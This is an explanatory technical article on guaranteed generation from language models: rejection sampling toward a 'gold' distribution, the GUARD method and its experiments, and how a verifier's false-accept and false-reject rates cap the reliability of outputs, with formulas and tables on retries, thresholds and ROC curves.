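# Constraint verifiers for language model outputs, and how their quality limits guaranteed generation

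## What does guaranteed generation promise, and what does it leave to the verifier?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it. It stops when it draws a marker that ends the text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts, and sampling from the model means drawing a text from that distribution. Below, a stands for the model and a(y) for the probability that it produces the text y.

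Many uses of a language model come with a condition that every output must meet. For example, code must compile, and a reply to one customer must not contain another customer's address. Such all-or-nothing conditions are called hard constraints. Instructions and further training make violations rarer, but a model with even a small probability of violating a constraint will probably do so eventually if enough people use it. In guaranteed generation, a second program checks each finished text, and the user receives only texts that pass.

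Research papers tend to use "constraint" both for what the designer wants and for the program that checks it. Here, the requirement is what the designer wants of an output, and r(y) = 1 means that the text y meets it. The verifier is the program or model that accepts or rejects outputs, and b(y) = 1 means that it accepts y. A guaranteed generation scheme has access to b but not r.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes rejection sampling as the simplest unbiased way to sample under a constraint. It draws a text from the model, returns it if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This can take many draws. If the verifier accepts a share s of the model's outputs (the acceptance rate), the procedure needs 1/s draws on average, and as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, there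 is no upper limit on the number in any single case. With s = 0.005, the average is 200 draws, and about one request in 150 takes more than 1,000. Later methods, such as the one in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025), avoid some of these draws by never repeating a rejected sample.

### The gold distribution

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, worked out what an ideal scheme would deliver and how near a practical one can come. They call their framework GUARD. Passing the verifier every time is not enough for them, since a program that always returned the same acceptable sentence would manage that. They also want the output to stay as close as possible to what the base model would have written. The distribution that does both, which they call the gold model, is

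g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of a(y) b(y) over all texts y.

The gold distribution g gives every rejected text probability zero and divides the probability of every accepted text by Z, the base model's acceptance rate s, so that the total is one again. This leaves the relative probabilities of accepted texts unchanged. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences pass the verifier, the ratio under g is still 100.

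To make "as close as possible" exact, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p||a) is the average of log(p(y)/a(y)) over texts drawn from p; it is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For any distribution p that produces only accepted texts, a few lines of algebra give

KL(p||a) = KL(p||g) + KL(g||a), with KL(g||a) = −log s.

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when p = g, so g is the unique closest distribution to the base model among those that produce only texts the verifier accepts. The second term is the smallest distortion any such distribution can have. For a constraint that one text in 435 satisfies, it is about 6.07 in natural logarithms.

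Rejection sampling from the base model samples exactly from g. Each round returns a particular text y with probability a(y)b(y), and further rounds keep the same proportions. The remaining problem is therefore the amount of compute it takes.

The definition of g does not include the requirement r. If a text violates r but the verifier accepts it, g multiplies its probability by 1/s, as it does for every accepted text.

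### Why training alone does not get there

Fine-tuning a model (continuing its training) on acceptable texts can make unacceptable ones rarer but can't rule them out, so it doesn't remove the need for repeated draws. Kim and colleagues consider a verifier that rejects any text containing the token "bad". A developer could sample a large dataset from the model, delete the texts that contain the token, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The new model would use "bad" less often, but it would still use it sometimes. This is because a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every text that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible after it. The same is true of PPO and DPO, two widely used methods for training models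 on human preferences.

Standard reinforcement learning would not produce g even if training succeeded perfectly. In their slides on the paper, Kim and colleagues compare g with the distribution that such training aims for when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. That distribution is proportional to a(y)·exp(b(y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. A rejected text keeps weight a(y), and an accepted one gets a(y)·exp(1/β). If β = 0.1, acceptance multiplies a text's weight by about 22,000. If the base model also passes 0.23% of the time, roughly 1.9% of the perfectly trained model's outputs would still fail the verifier. That may be tolerable in some settings. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which trains models to prove theorems, gives up some strictness toward the verifier to keep more of the model's initial diversity. It describes the risk as small for theorem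 proving but more worrying when the aim is to make a model follow a behavioral policy.

A developer can force exact zeros by deleting the token "bad" from the options at every step and rescaling the probabilities of the others, but this changes the distribution, for reasons that concern the checking of unfinished text. Theorem 1 of the GUARD paper shows that, if P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model can in general reproduce g exactly. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid is slow but checking a full one takes seconds.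 They report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog Computational Complexity, still lists the question as open, so the theorem's conclusion depends on an unproved assumption.

The theorem states that there are a base model a and a verifier b, both computable in polynomial time, such that no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the distribution g. The proof builds the pair from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values makes a given logical formula true.

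1. The base model writes strings of the form problem#assignment, a formula followed by a proposed value for each variable. It gives every well-formed string some positive probability, whether or not the assignment works.

2. The verifier checks the format and then substitutes the values into the formula. Take the formula "(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3)". The assignment 1 1 0 makes it true and passes; 0 1 0 makes the first bracket false and fails. Substituting values is fast.

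3. The gold distribution therefore puts positive probability on exactly those strings in which the assignment solves the problem. A formula with no solution never appears in it.

4. Suppose an efficient autoregressive model a′ had this same distribution. Anyone could then feed it a formula, up to the # sign, and multiply the probabilities that a′ gives to the successive tokens. A positive product would mean that the formula has a solution, and a product of zero that it has none. That procedure would decide 3SAT in polynomial time. Since 3SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, it would follow that P = NP.

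The argument depends only on which texts have positive probability, so it also rules out an a′ with the same set of possible outputs as g but different probabilities.

The theorem's practical importance is less clear than the word "impossible" suggests, because it shows only that some bad pair exists, and many constraints are harmless. If the verifier demands a fixed opening, the model can continue from that opening, and the result is g. Kim and colleagues also mention n-gram models, an older and simpler kind of language model, for which a standard construction yields g whenever the constraint is that some word must or must not appear. The paper also formally defines an autoregressive model as having real-valued scores and a softmax. Such a model gives every text a positive probability, so it can't match a gold distribution that excludes any text, and showing this requires no assumption about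 P and NP. The theorem is therefore informative mainly for models that can set a probability to exactly zero, as token deletion does.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that producing a single acceptable string can be NP-hard even when checking a string is easy and the model gives every string a positive probability. A rejection sampler can therefore guarantee that any text it returns passes the verifier, but not how long the user will wait for it.

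### Train first, then reject

GUARD combines training with rejection sampling. A developer first trains an autoregressive model a′, the proposal, to approximate g. The system then samples from a′ until the verifier b accepts an output, and returns that output. Every returned output has therefore passed b, even if a′ was poorly trained. The distribution of returned outputs, g′, is proportional to a′(y)b(y). It equals g when a′ is the untrained base model. Training a′ makes sampling faster but causes g′ to differ from g to some degree.

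Theorem 2 puts a number on that price:

KL(g||a′) = KL(g||g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′).

On accepted texts, g′(y) is a′(y) divided by the acceptance rate of a′, so log(g(y)/g′(y)) equals log(g(y)/a′(y)) plus the logarithm of that rate. Averaging over texts drawn from g gives the equation. The left side measures how far the proposal is from the gold distribution g. The right side adds the distance of the delivered outputs from g to a measure of wasted draws, which is zero when the verifier accepts everything. Neither term can be negative, so training that shrinks the left side lowers the upper bound on both. The base model is one extreme case, where the delivered outputs match g exactly and the whole divergence comes from wasted draws.

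Kim and colleagues tried several ways of obtaining the proposal a′. Prompting the base model with the constraint, as in "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", takes the least compute. Another option is supervised fine-tuning on base-model samples that passed the verifier, which works poorly when few pass. They preferred distributional policy gradient, which samples from the current proposal, ignores rejected texts, and raises the probability of each accepted text in proportion to g(y)/a′(y). An accepted text that is likely under the base model but unlikely under the proposal therefore gets a large increase, which helps keep the proposal from narrowing to a few phrasings that reliably pass. As the proposal improves, more of its samples pass, so training has more accepted texts to learn from. Because few samples pass at first, they began by fine-tuning on the accepted texts among 10,000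 prompted samples, a variant they call warm-start.

They also compared rejection with more elaborate samplers that approach g in the limit. They started from a deliberately mediocre proposal and measured the error by where a keyword fell in the text. Halving that error took 1.36 times the computation with quasi-rejection sampling and ten times with a Markov chain method. Training a better proposal looked more worthwhile than using these samplers.

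### The two experiments

Both experiments used constraints that the base model rarely satisfies.

| | Keyword | Story ending |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2B | GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories |
| Text to generate | 30 tokens, with no prompt | the rest of a story after two negative opening sentences |
| Verifier accepts if | the text contains the string "amazing" | a classifier scores the last sentence above 0.98 for joy |
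| Samples drawn in training | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Acceptance rate of the base model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate after training | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average draws per output | 435, then 2.4 | 200, then 3.3 |

In the keyword experiment, the acceptance rate rose about 180-fold. Supervised fine-tuning did worse for the same number of samples and eventually stopped improving, which is unsurprising because only about 1,800 of 800,000 base-model samples would have contained the word "amazing". The outputs of the warm-start version had a divergence of 0.633 from g. Kim and colleagues also built a crude sampler that lets the model generate freely and forces "amazing" as the last token if it has not yet appeared. Its outputs always pass the verifier, but their divergence from g was 6.06.

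Prompting also produced high acceptance rates, but the resulting texts were noticeably different from gold samples. The required word clustered near the beginning and the texts resembled each other more, and a verifier that checks only for the word cannot detect either difference. On Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a set of texts has in common (lower is more diverse), gold samples scored 0.315 for two-word sequences, GUARD's samples 0.342 and the filtered prompted samples 0.438.

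The second experiment used openings from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories. Kim and colleagues picked five openings with the lowest positivity scores, such as one about an uncle who could not afford health care and fell ill. The model had to continue each story so that its last sentence was positive. The acceptance rate rose about 60-fold, and diversity was again close to that of gold samples (0.753 against 0.744 on the same measure; prompting scored 0.827). Prompted stories tended to turn cheerful abruptly and early.

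### Two verifiers, one guarantee

Both experiments necessarily score 100% on constraint satisfaction, because the sampler returns only outputs that the verifier b accepts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this holds by definition and concentrate on acceptance rates and distance from g, neither of which involves the requirement r. How useful the 100% is to someone who cares about the requirement depends on the verifier, and the two verifiers here are very different.

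For the keyword, the requirement is that the text contain the string "amazing", and the verifier searches for that string. So r(y) = b(y) for every text y, and the guarantee applies fully to the requirement. If the designer had instead required the word "amazing", the same verifier would wrongly accept a text that contained only "amazingly".

The story verifier measures a happy ending only indirectly. Kim and colleagues treated a story as ending well if its last sentence was highly positive, and used a classifier's score to judge that. The main text credits the classifier to Hartmann, but the appendix and the slides link to a later version that another developer trained further. Hartmann's model card, *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, reports 66% accuracy at sorting texts into seven emotional categories, where guessing would achieve 14%. michellejieli's card for the later version, *Fine-tuned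 DistilRoBERTa-base for Emotion Classification*, gives no accuracy figure. It describes further training on transcripts of the television series *Friends* and lists dialogue from shows and films as the intended use.

Choosing among seven emotions is a different task from deciding whether one of them scores above 0.98, and the high threshold presumably screens out many doubtful cases, so it doesn't follow that a third of the accepted endings were not positive. But neither card gives an error rate for the verifier's task. The choice of classifier can also change the result. Both cards use the sentence "I love this!" as their example, and the original classifier gives it a joy score of 0.977, while the later version gives it 0.989. With the threshold at 0.98, only the later version would accept the sentence.

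The sample stories in the paper's appendix show the gap between passing the verifier and having a happy ending. In one story from GUARD's trained proposal, the uncle receives medicine, recovers and is grateful, which is a happy ending. In another, from the prompted version with the same verifier, the narrator hopes that the uncle and a grandmother will get better someday, and signs off with "Best of luck! Ever!" Nobody has recovered, but the story passed and counts toward the 100% as the first one does. The verifier could also reject a story that has a happy ending. If a story ended with the uncle walking out of the hospital but described it in flat words, it might well score below the threshold, and the sampler would discard it.

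*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) draws the same distinction for engineering software. It follows a 1997 argument by Zave and Jackson that a specification ensures a requirement is met only when combined with knowledge of the domain. A checker can test a formal property correctly even if that property leaves out part of what people wanted. The happy ending example has this problem, and its checker can also make mistakes.

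Most of the uses Kim and colleagues propose resemble the story case. In their slides, they ask for "strict guarantees on our requirements" and list a toxicity detector, a keyword check and a checker for leaks of personal information as possible verifiers. In the paper's conclusion, they suggest enforcing ethical guidelines and resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to manipulate a model into producing prohibited content. Of these, only the keyword check is a plain string search. In an appendix on limitations, they concede that if the filter misjudges whether outputs meet the true requirements, GUARD can respect the filter and still produce undesirable text. They call the design of an accurate filter "undoubtedly important" but beyond the scope of their work.

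## How do a verifier's mistakes limit what can be guaranteed?

Kim and colleagues left the filter's accuracy out of their work, but its effect on a guarantee follows from three rates. The base rate q is the share of the generator's unfiltered outputs that meet the requirement. The true-accept rate t is the share of those outputs that the verifier accepts. The false-accept rate f is the share of violating outputs that it accepts. Many papers call f the false positive rate, but in work on safety classifiers "false positive" usually means a harmless text that the classifier flagged, which is the opposite mistake.

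### The violation rate

Suppose a model writes 100,000 texts, of which 230 meet the requirement. The verifier accepts all 230 and correctly rejects 99.9% of the other 99,770, but still accepts about 100 that violate the requirement. The user receives one of about 330 accepted texts, 30% of which are violations.

In general, outputs that meet the requirement and pass make up a share qt of everything the model writes, and violations that pass make up (1−q)f. The acceptance rate is therefore

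s = qt + (1−q)f,

and the violation rate, the share of accepted outputs that violate the requirement, is

v = (1−q)f / s.

This is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to read as odds:

v/(1−v) = [(1−q)/q] · [f/t].

The first factor on the right is the odds of a violation before filtering. The verifier multiplies these odds by f/t. A verifier with t = 95% and f = 5% cuts the odds by a factor of 19 for every generator on which it has those rates. Whether that is enough depends on the odds before filtering. The table gives v for verifiers that accept every valid output (t = 1).

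| Base rate q | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 31% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.23% | 96% | 81% | 30% | 4.2% |

The probability v that a returned text is a violation does not depend on how many samples were drawn. The sampler returns a violation on draw k if it rejects the first k−1 texts and then accepts a bad one, which has probability (1−s)^(k−1)·(1−q)f. The probability that it returns any text on draw k is (1−s)^(k−1)·s. The ratio of the two is v for every k, so a text accepted on the thousandth draw is as likely to be a violation as one accepted on the first. This assumes that the draws are independent and that q, t and f stay the same, which is reasonable for repeated draws on one prompt but fails across a mixture of prompts.

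A designer who has a target for v can solve for the false-accept rate it requires:

f ≤ [v/(1−v)] · [qt/(1−q)].

In the keyword experiment, q was 0.0023, but a string search has f = 0, so the word's rarity only makes generation slower. If a requirement is met just as rarely but takes judgment to check, then for a target of v = 1% with t = 1, f can be at most about 2.3 in 100,000. Few verifiers that rely on judgment are likely to be that accurate, and a rate that small is also hard to measure.

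The happy-ending experiment has the same problem, except that its acceptance rate is known (0.5%) and its false-accept rate is not. Suppose the classifier accepted 0.1% of stories without a happy ending. Nearly all of the base model's stories lack one, so false accepts would make up about 0.1% of all its stories. Since only 0.5% of stories passed, about a fifth of the delivered stories would be violations. If the false-accept rate were 0.5%, false accepts could account for every acceptance.

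A common requirement is much less strict. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agents, in which a language model carries out a long task in steps that build on each other. If the agent retries each step until the verifier accepts it, and one uncaught error spoils the result, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1−v)^n. At v = 1%, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. On chains of 16 arithmetic steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an error on 4.9% of steps, and without checking it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. To get 90% of such chains right, v must be below about 0.66%. Since q is 0.951, a verifier that accepts every correct step (t = 1) could achieve that while accepting up to 13% of wrong steps. However, the calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, and Zhao and colleagues found that error rates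 varied sharply from one step to another.

### The distribution users receive

The gold distribution g covers the texts the verifier accepts. The distribution a designer actually wants is the base model restricted to texts that meet the requirement:

g*(y) = a(y) r(y) / q.

The first case is a verifier that accepts every valid text, so t = 1 and its only mistakes are false accepts. A valid text then has probability a(y)/q under g* and a(y)/s under g. Since s is larger than q, every valid text is less likely under g than under g*, and the missing probability goes to the accepted violations. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of texts. The difference is largest for the set of accepted violations, which has probability v under g and 0 under g*, so the distance is v.

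The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes one line. The ratio g*(y)/g(y) equals s/q for every valid text, and with t = 1 the quotient q/s is the share of accepted texts that are valid, so

KL(g*||g) = log(s/q) = −log(1−v).

At v = 20% this divergence is 0.22. The divergence tells us little about safety unless we know what causes it. In the keyword experiment, GUARD's outputs had a divergence of 0.633 from their target, all of it from changes in the relative frequency of acceptable texts. If violations were the only cause, the same divergence would mean that 47% of outputs violated the requirement. The divergence in the other direction, KL(g||g*), is infinite whenever v is above zero, because g then produces texts that g* excludes.

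A perfect sampler for g therefore still misses the intended distribution by v.

### What false rejections cost

The most obvious effect of rejecting valid outputs is slower generation. When f is negligible, s is about qt, so a verifier that rejects half of the valid outputs doubles the average number of draws.

A lower t also raises the violation rate. The odds of a violation are proportional to f/t, so halving t doubles them, because there are half as many accepted valid texts for the same number of false accepts. In the example with q = 0.0023 and a 1% target, a verifier with t = 0.5 would need an f of about 1.2 in 100,000.

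The effect on content depends on which valid texts the verifier rejects. If it rejected valid texts at random, those that passed would still be a fair sample of all valid texts. Real verifiers tend to reject particular kinds of text. A filter meant to stop leaked phone numbers might reject every text with a long run of digits, including valid texts that contain order numbers. Drawing more samples can't recover these texts, since a deterministic filter rejects the same text every time. When t is below 1, the total variation distance between g and g* is the larger of v and 1−t, and KL(g*||g) is infinite because some texts with positive probability under g* can never be delivered.

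On some prompts, this can rule out every valid answer. If a customer asks for an order number, the digit filter rejects every correct reply, so t = 0 for that prompt even though the model answers it well. Only violations and useless replies can then pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, note that a verifier could reject every correct solution to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. They generally regard false rejections as the lesser problem, because a system can keep generating until a correct solution passes.

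That reply assumes there is time for another attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed a coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. A single unfiltered attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. When the system submitted an attempt only if a language model judge scored it above 0.5, it resolved 25.1%, which implies that the judge rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches. With only one attempt per issue, the system could not replace them. A user who would rather have no patch than a wrong one might still prefer the filtered system.

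### A limited number of attempts

Practical systems stop after some number of draws N and return nothing if none passed, which is called abstention. For independent draws on one prompt, Iyengar's formula for the probability of delivering a correct output is

S_N = (qt/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is 1−v whether the system returns the first accepted output or picks one at random from all those accepted in a batch. The second factor is the probability that at least one of the N outputs passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches one, so S_N approaches 1−v.

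Take q = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The ceiling is 0.27/0.305, or 88.5%.

| Attempts N | Correct output delivered | Violation delivered | Nothing delivered | At least one of the N outputs is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 3.5% | 69.5% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 7.6% | 33.6% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 97.2% |
| 30 | 88.5% | 11.5% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Research on repeated sampling often reports the last column, coverage, which is what the system could deliver if a verifier could always pick out a correct output. After ten samples, the gap between coverage and delivered correct outputs is 11 points, and further sampling does not close it. The gap can be far wider. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that coverage for the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% with enough samples, while accuracy stayed near 43% when the system returned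 the most common answer, a widely used substitute for a verifier.

The effect of false accepts is hard to detect when N is small. Iyengar proves that they lower S_N by at most N·f, compared with a verifier that has the same t and no false accepts. With f = 0.1% and N = 5, the loss is at most half a percentage point, so a test at N = 5 could easily miss a flaw that matters at N = 5,000.

More attempts turn abstentions into correct outputs and violations in a fixed ratio. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, works out when that exchange is worth making. Let a correct output be worth V, a violation cost L, an attempt cost c, and an abstention count as zero. Raising the cap from N to N+1 matters only if the verifier rejected the first N outputs, so it changes the expected value by

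(1−s)^N · [V·qt − L·(1−q)f − c].

In Emadi's example, an attempt is correct with probability q = 0.2, and the verifier accepts correct outputs at rate t = 0.9 and incorrect ones at rate f = 0.05. The share of delivered outputs that are correct, v, is therefore about 82%. If a violation does five times as much harm as a correct output does good, the expected value of each attempt is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02, so attempts lose value even if they are free. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit is v/(1−v), here 4.5. The expected value doesn't depend on N, so its sign is the same for every attempt. Under these assumptions, the system should therefore retry until an output is accepted if the value is positive, and make no attempts if it is negative.

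### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues found intermediate optima when they measured the effect of false accepts on real programs. They used HumanEval, which has 164 small Python problems, and MBPP, a larger set of simple programming tasks. Each problem comes with a few tests written by people, which served as the verifier. To judge whether a program was actually correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which other researchers had added many more tests. A program that passed the original tests but failed the added ones counted as a false accept. They dropped tasks where a program could pass the added tests but fail the original ones, so there were no false rejections and t was 1.

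One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B picked them out correctly but converted each one to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed added tests that included fractions.

The researchers collected at least 200 programs per problem and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, using models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across model families. This limits how much a weak model can gain from retries. If 80% of its accepted programs are correct and a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. Several of the models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. The effect came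 mainly from problems with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems the researchers kept, more than a tenth of accepted programs were wrong.

Iyengar presents a reanalysis of these HumanEval data as a replication, but it measures a different quantity from the one Stroebl and colleagues plot. Iyengar reports f, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rose with ability across 17 models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues plot 1−v, the share of passing programs that are correct. The results appear to conflict, but f and 1−v can rise together. If 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's were correct (invented figures), these values of f would give v = 12% and v = 3%. The strong model's wrong programs are harder to catch, plausibly because they are nearly right, but there are so few of them that its accepted programs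 are still more reliable. Because f depends on both the verifier and the generator, a developer who changes the model has to measure it again.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated how many attempts are worth making by giving each correct program a value of 1, subtracting a penalty between 0 and 8 for each false accept, and ignoring the computation used. They shuffled the 200 stored programs for each problem 1,000 times and averaged the score for every cap on attempts up to 200. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best cap was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. At high enough penalties, it was zero. At low penalties, the best cap was much higher for some model families, such as Code Llama, than for Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

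These experiments cover short programs and models from 2024 or earlier. Current models have a higher q on such problems, which raises the ceiling without removing it. People wrote the original tests for these exact problems. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a deployed system would more often have to rely on program-generated tests, which might also reject correct solutions.

### Why late acceptances are worse

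The intermediate optimum arises because some prompts are harder for the model than others, and each rejection is evidence that the prompt is a hard one. A prompt with acceptance rate s is still unanswered after k attempts with probability (1−s)^k, so prompts with a low s make up a growing share of the unanswered prompts as k increases.

In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the rest are hard. A single attempt succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values imply the following figures.

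| Attempt | Share of unanswered tasks that are hard | Share of programs accepted on this attempt that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

For any one task, v is the same on every attempt, at 3.6% for an easy task and 63% for a hard one. But the mix of tasks among accepted programs changes, from mostly easy on the first attempt to almost all hard by the third. If a false accept does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best cap here is two attempts.

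The changing mixture also affects how to calculate v for a whole service. If a developer collects single attempts on all these tasks, 16% of the accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited retries, every task eventually gets an accepted program, and 28% of them are wrong. The error rate is higher because retries give hard tasks the same weight as easy ones, even though few single attempts at hard tasks pass. Using an overall q also hides differences in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Iyengar found that ten attempts solved 61% of them, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

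The same thing happens when developers use a verifier to select training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula for v with t = 1 and notes that the number of samples does not appear in it. But when developers draw many samples, more of the very hard problems end up with an accepted solution, and those solutions are more likely to be wrong.

Changing the order of the attempts saves time but does not raise the maximum share of problems that can be solved. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compared retrying each problem until the verifier accepts an answer with going through all the unsolved problems in rounds, one attempt at a time. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with artificial verifier errors. Working in rounds solved more problems for the same number of attempts. But with f = 25% and t = 95%,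 both methods ended with a correct accepted answer on 63.1% of the questions, and extra attempts did not increase that share. Presumably the verifier had accepted wrong answers to the other questions, so they were not tried again.

When attempts are limited, a worse verifier can lead to more solved problems. Meir and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, retrying each problem until the verifier accepted an answer. With as many total attempts as there were problems, the system solved 33.6% of them using a perfect verifier and 67.5% using one that accepted a quarter of wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers let the system move on from problems that would otherwise have used up most of its attempts. With three times as many attempts, the system solved 98.3% using the perfect verifier and 90.3% using the imperfect one.

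### Prompts the model cannot satisfy

The extreme case is a prompt on which the model never meets the requirement, perhaps because the request contradicts itself. Then q = 0, the acceptance rate is f, and every accepted output is a violation (v = 1). If f is above zero, a sampler with no retry limit is certain to return a violation, after 1/f draws on average, or 1,000 draws when f = 0.1%. The user receives an output that the verifier has accepted, and the only sign of a problem in the logs is that the request took a long time.

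A cap on retries limits how often the system returns a violation. With the same f and a cap of 100, the system returns a violation on such a prompt 9.5% of the time and abstains otherwise. Each draw produces an accepted violation with probability at most f, so under a cap of N, the probability that a request ends in one is at most N·f, whatever q is. A cap of ten with f = 0.1% keeps violations below 1% of requests, as long as f is that low on every prompt.

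This bound is calculated over all requests, including those that end without an output. It does not limit v, the share of delivered outputs that are violations, which is still 100% on an impossible prompt. The bound is therefore most useful where abstention is acceptable, such as in a coding tool that can hand a problem back to a programmer. It is also of little use with a poor verifier. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports a false-accept rate (f) of about 0.71 for the small model Mistral-7B as a verifier. At that rate, the bound exceeds 100% after only two attempts, and the verifier can reduce the odds of a violation by a factor of 1.4 at most.

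### Verifiers that never accept a violation

None of these ceilings applies if f is exactly zero. A verifier that never accepts a violation is called sound, and one that never rejects a valid output is called complete. Soundness alone makes v = 0 for every base rate and every number of attempts. The finite-sample formula becomes

S_N = 1 − (1−qt)^N,

which approaches one as N grows whenever q and t are both above zero. Stroebl and colleagues make this exception themselves. Their standard example is a proof checker, a program that confirms each step of a formal mathematical proof, and they accept that for such tasks repeated sampling has no ceiling of the kind they found for programs. Retries let a weak model match a strong one there, if it can find a proof at all and someone will pay for the attempts.

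Incompleteness matters less when the verifier is sound. Rejecting valid outputs still slows generation and can exclude whole kinds of valid text, but it cannot raise the violation rate, because the verifier accepts no invalid outputs. This holds only if f is zero for the requirement itself, not just for the formal statement that a proof checker receives.

If the model cannot satisfy a prompt, a sound verifier rejects every draw. The system still needs a cap on the number of draws, but the cap determines only when the system abstains.

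## Can more samples, stricter thresholds or repeated checks raise the limit?

Few requirements have a sound verifier, so most designers can reduce the false-accept rate f but not eliminate it. Many verifiers score each output, and the designer chooses the threshold it must reach. Kim and colleagues used a joy score of 0.98 in the happy-ending experiment, but they could have chosen 0.9 or 0.999. A designer can also repeat a check or add a second verifier. These changes usually affect the true-accept rate t as well as f, and the violation rate depends on both.

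### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives the verifier one value of t and one of f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for all thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the verifier accepts everything, so the curve ends in the top right corner, where t and f are both 1. Raising the threshold moves the verifier's point along the curve toward the origin, where it accepts nothing. If the scores carry no information about the requirement, t equals f at every threshold and the curve is a diagonal line.

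Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid output scores higher than a randomly chosen violation. The area is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one. It can mislead when researchers calculate it over many prompts. A verifier that gives high scores to every output for easy prompts will have a large area, because most of those outputs are valid, but a sampler has to choose among outputs for the same prompt. For a language model judging patches on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an area of 0.79 across all issues and 0.75 within single issues.

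### What a stricter threshold can achieve

Let m = t/f, the factor by which the verifier cuts the odds of a violation. On the ROC curve, m is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the verifier's position. The share of accepted outputs that meet the requirement is then

1 − v = qm / (qm + 1 − q).

For a given base rate q, the threshold affects this share only through m. If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, raising the threshold never lowers m, and m approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. That slope sets the upper limit on accuracy, which for q = 0.1 is 91.7% if the slope is 100 and 99.1% if it is 1,000.

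*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and identifies the exception. If some valid outputs score higher than every violation, a high enough threshold gives f = 0 and keeps t positive. The verifier is then sound at that threshold, and the ceiling is 100%.

Stricter thresholds also raise the average number of draws per output, 1/s. The table shows two hypothetical verifiers, A and B, on a generator with q = 0.1.

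| Threshold | t | f | m | Accepted outputs that are valid | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (A and B) | 99% | 50% | 2 | 18.0% | 1.8 |
| Moderate (A and B) | 90% | 5% | 18 | 66.7% | 7.4 |
| Strict (A and B) | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 91.7% | 18 |
| Very strict (A) | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 91.7% | 183 |
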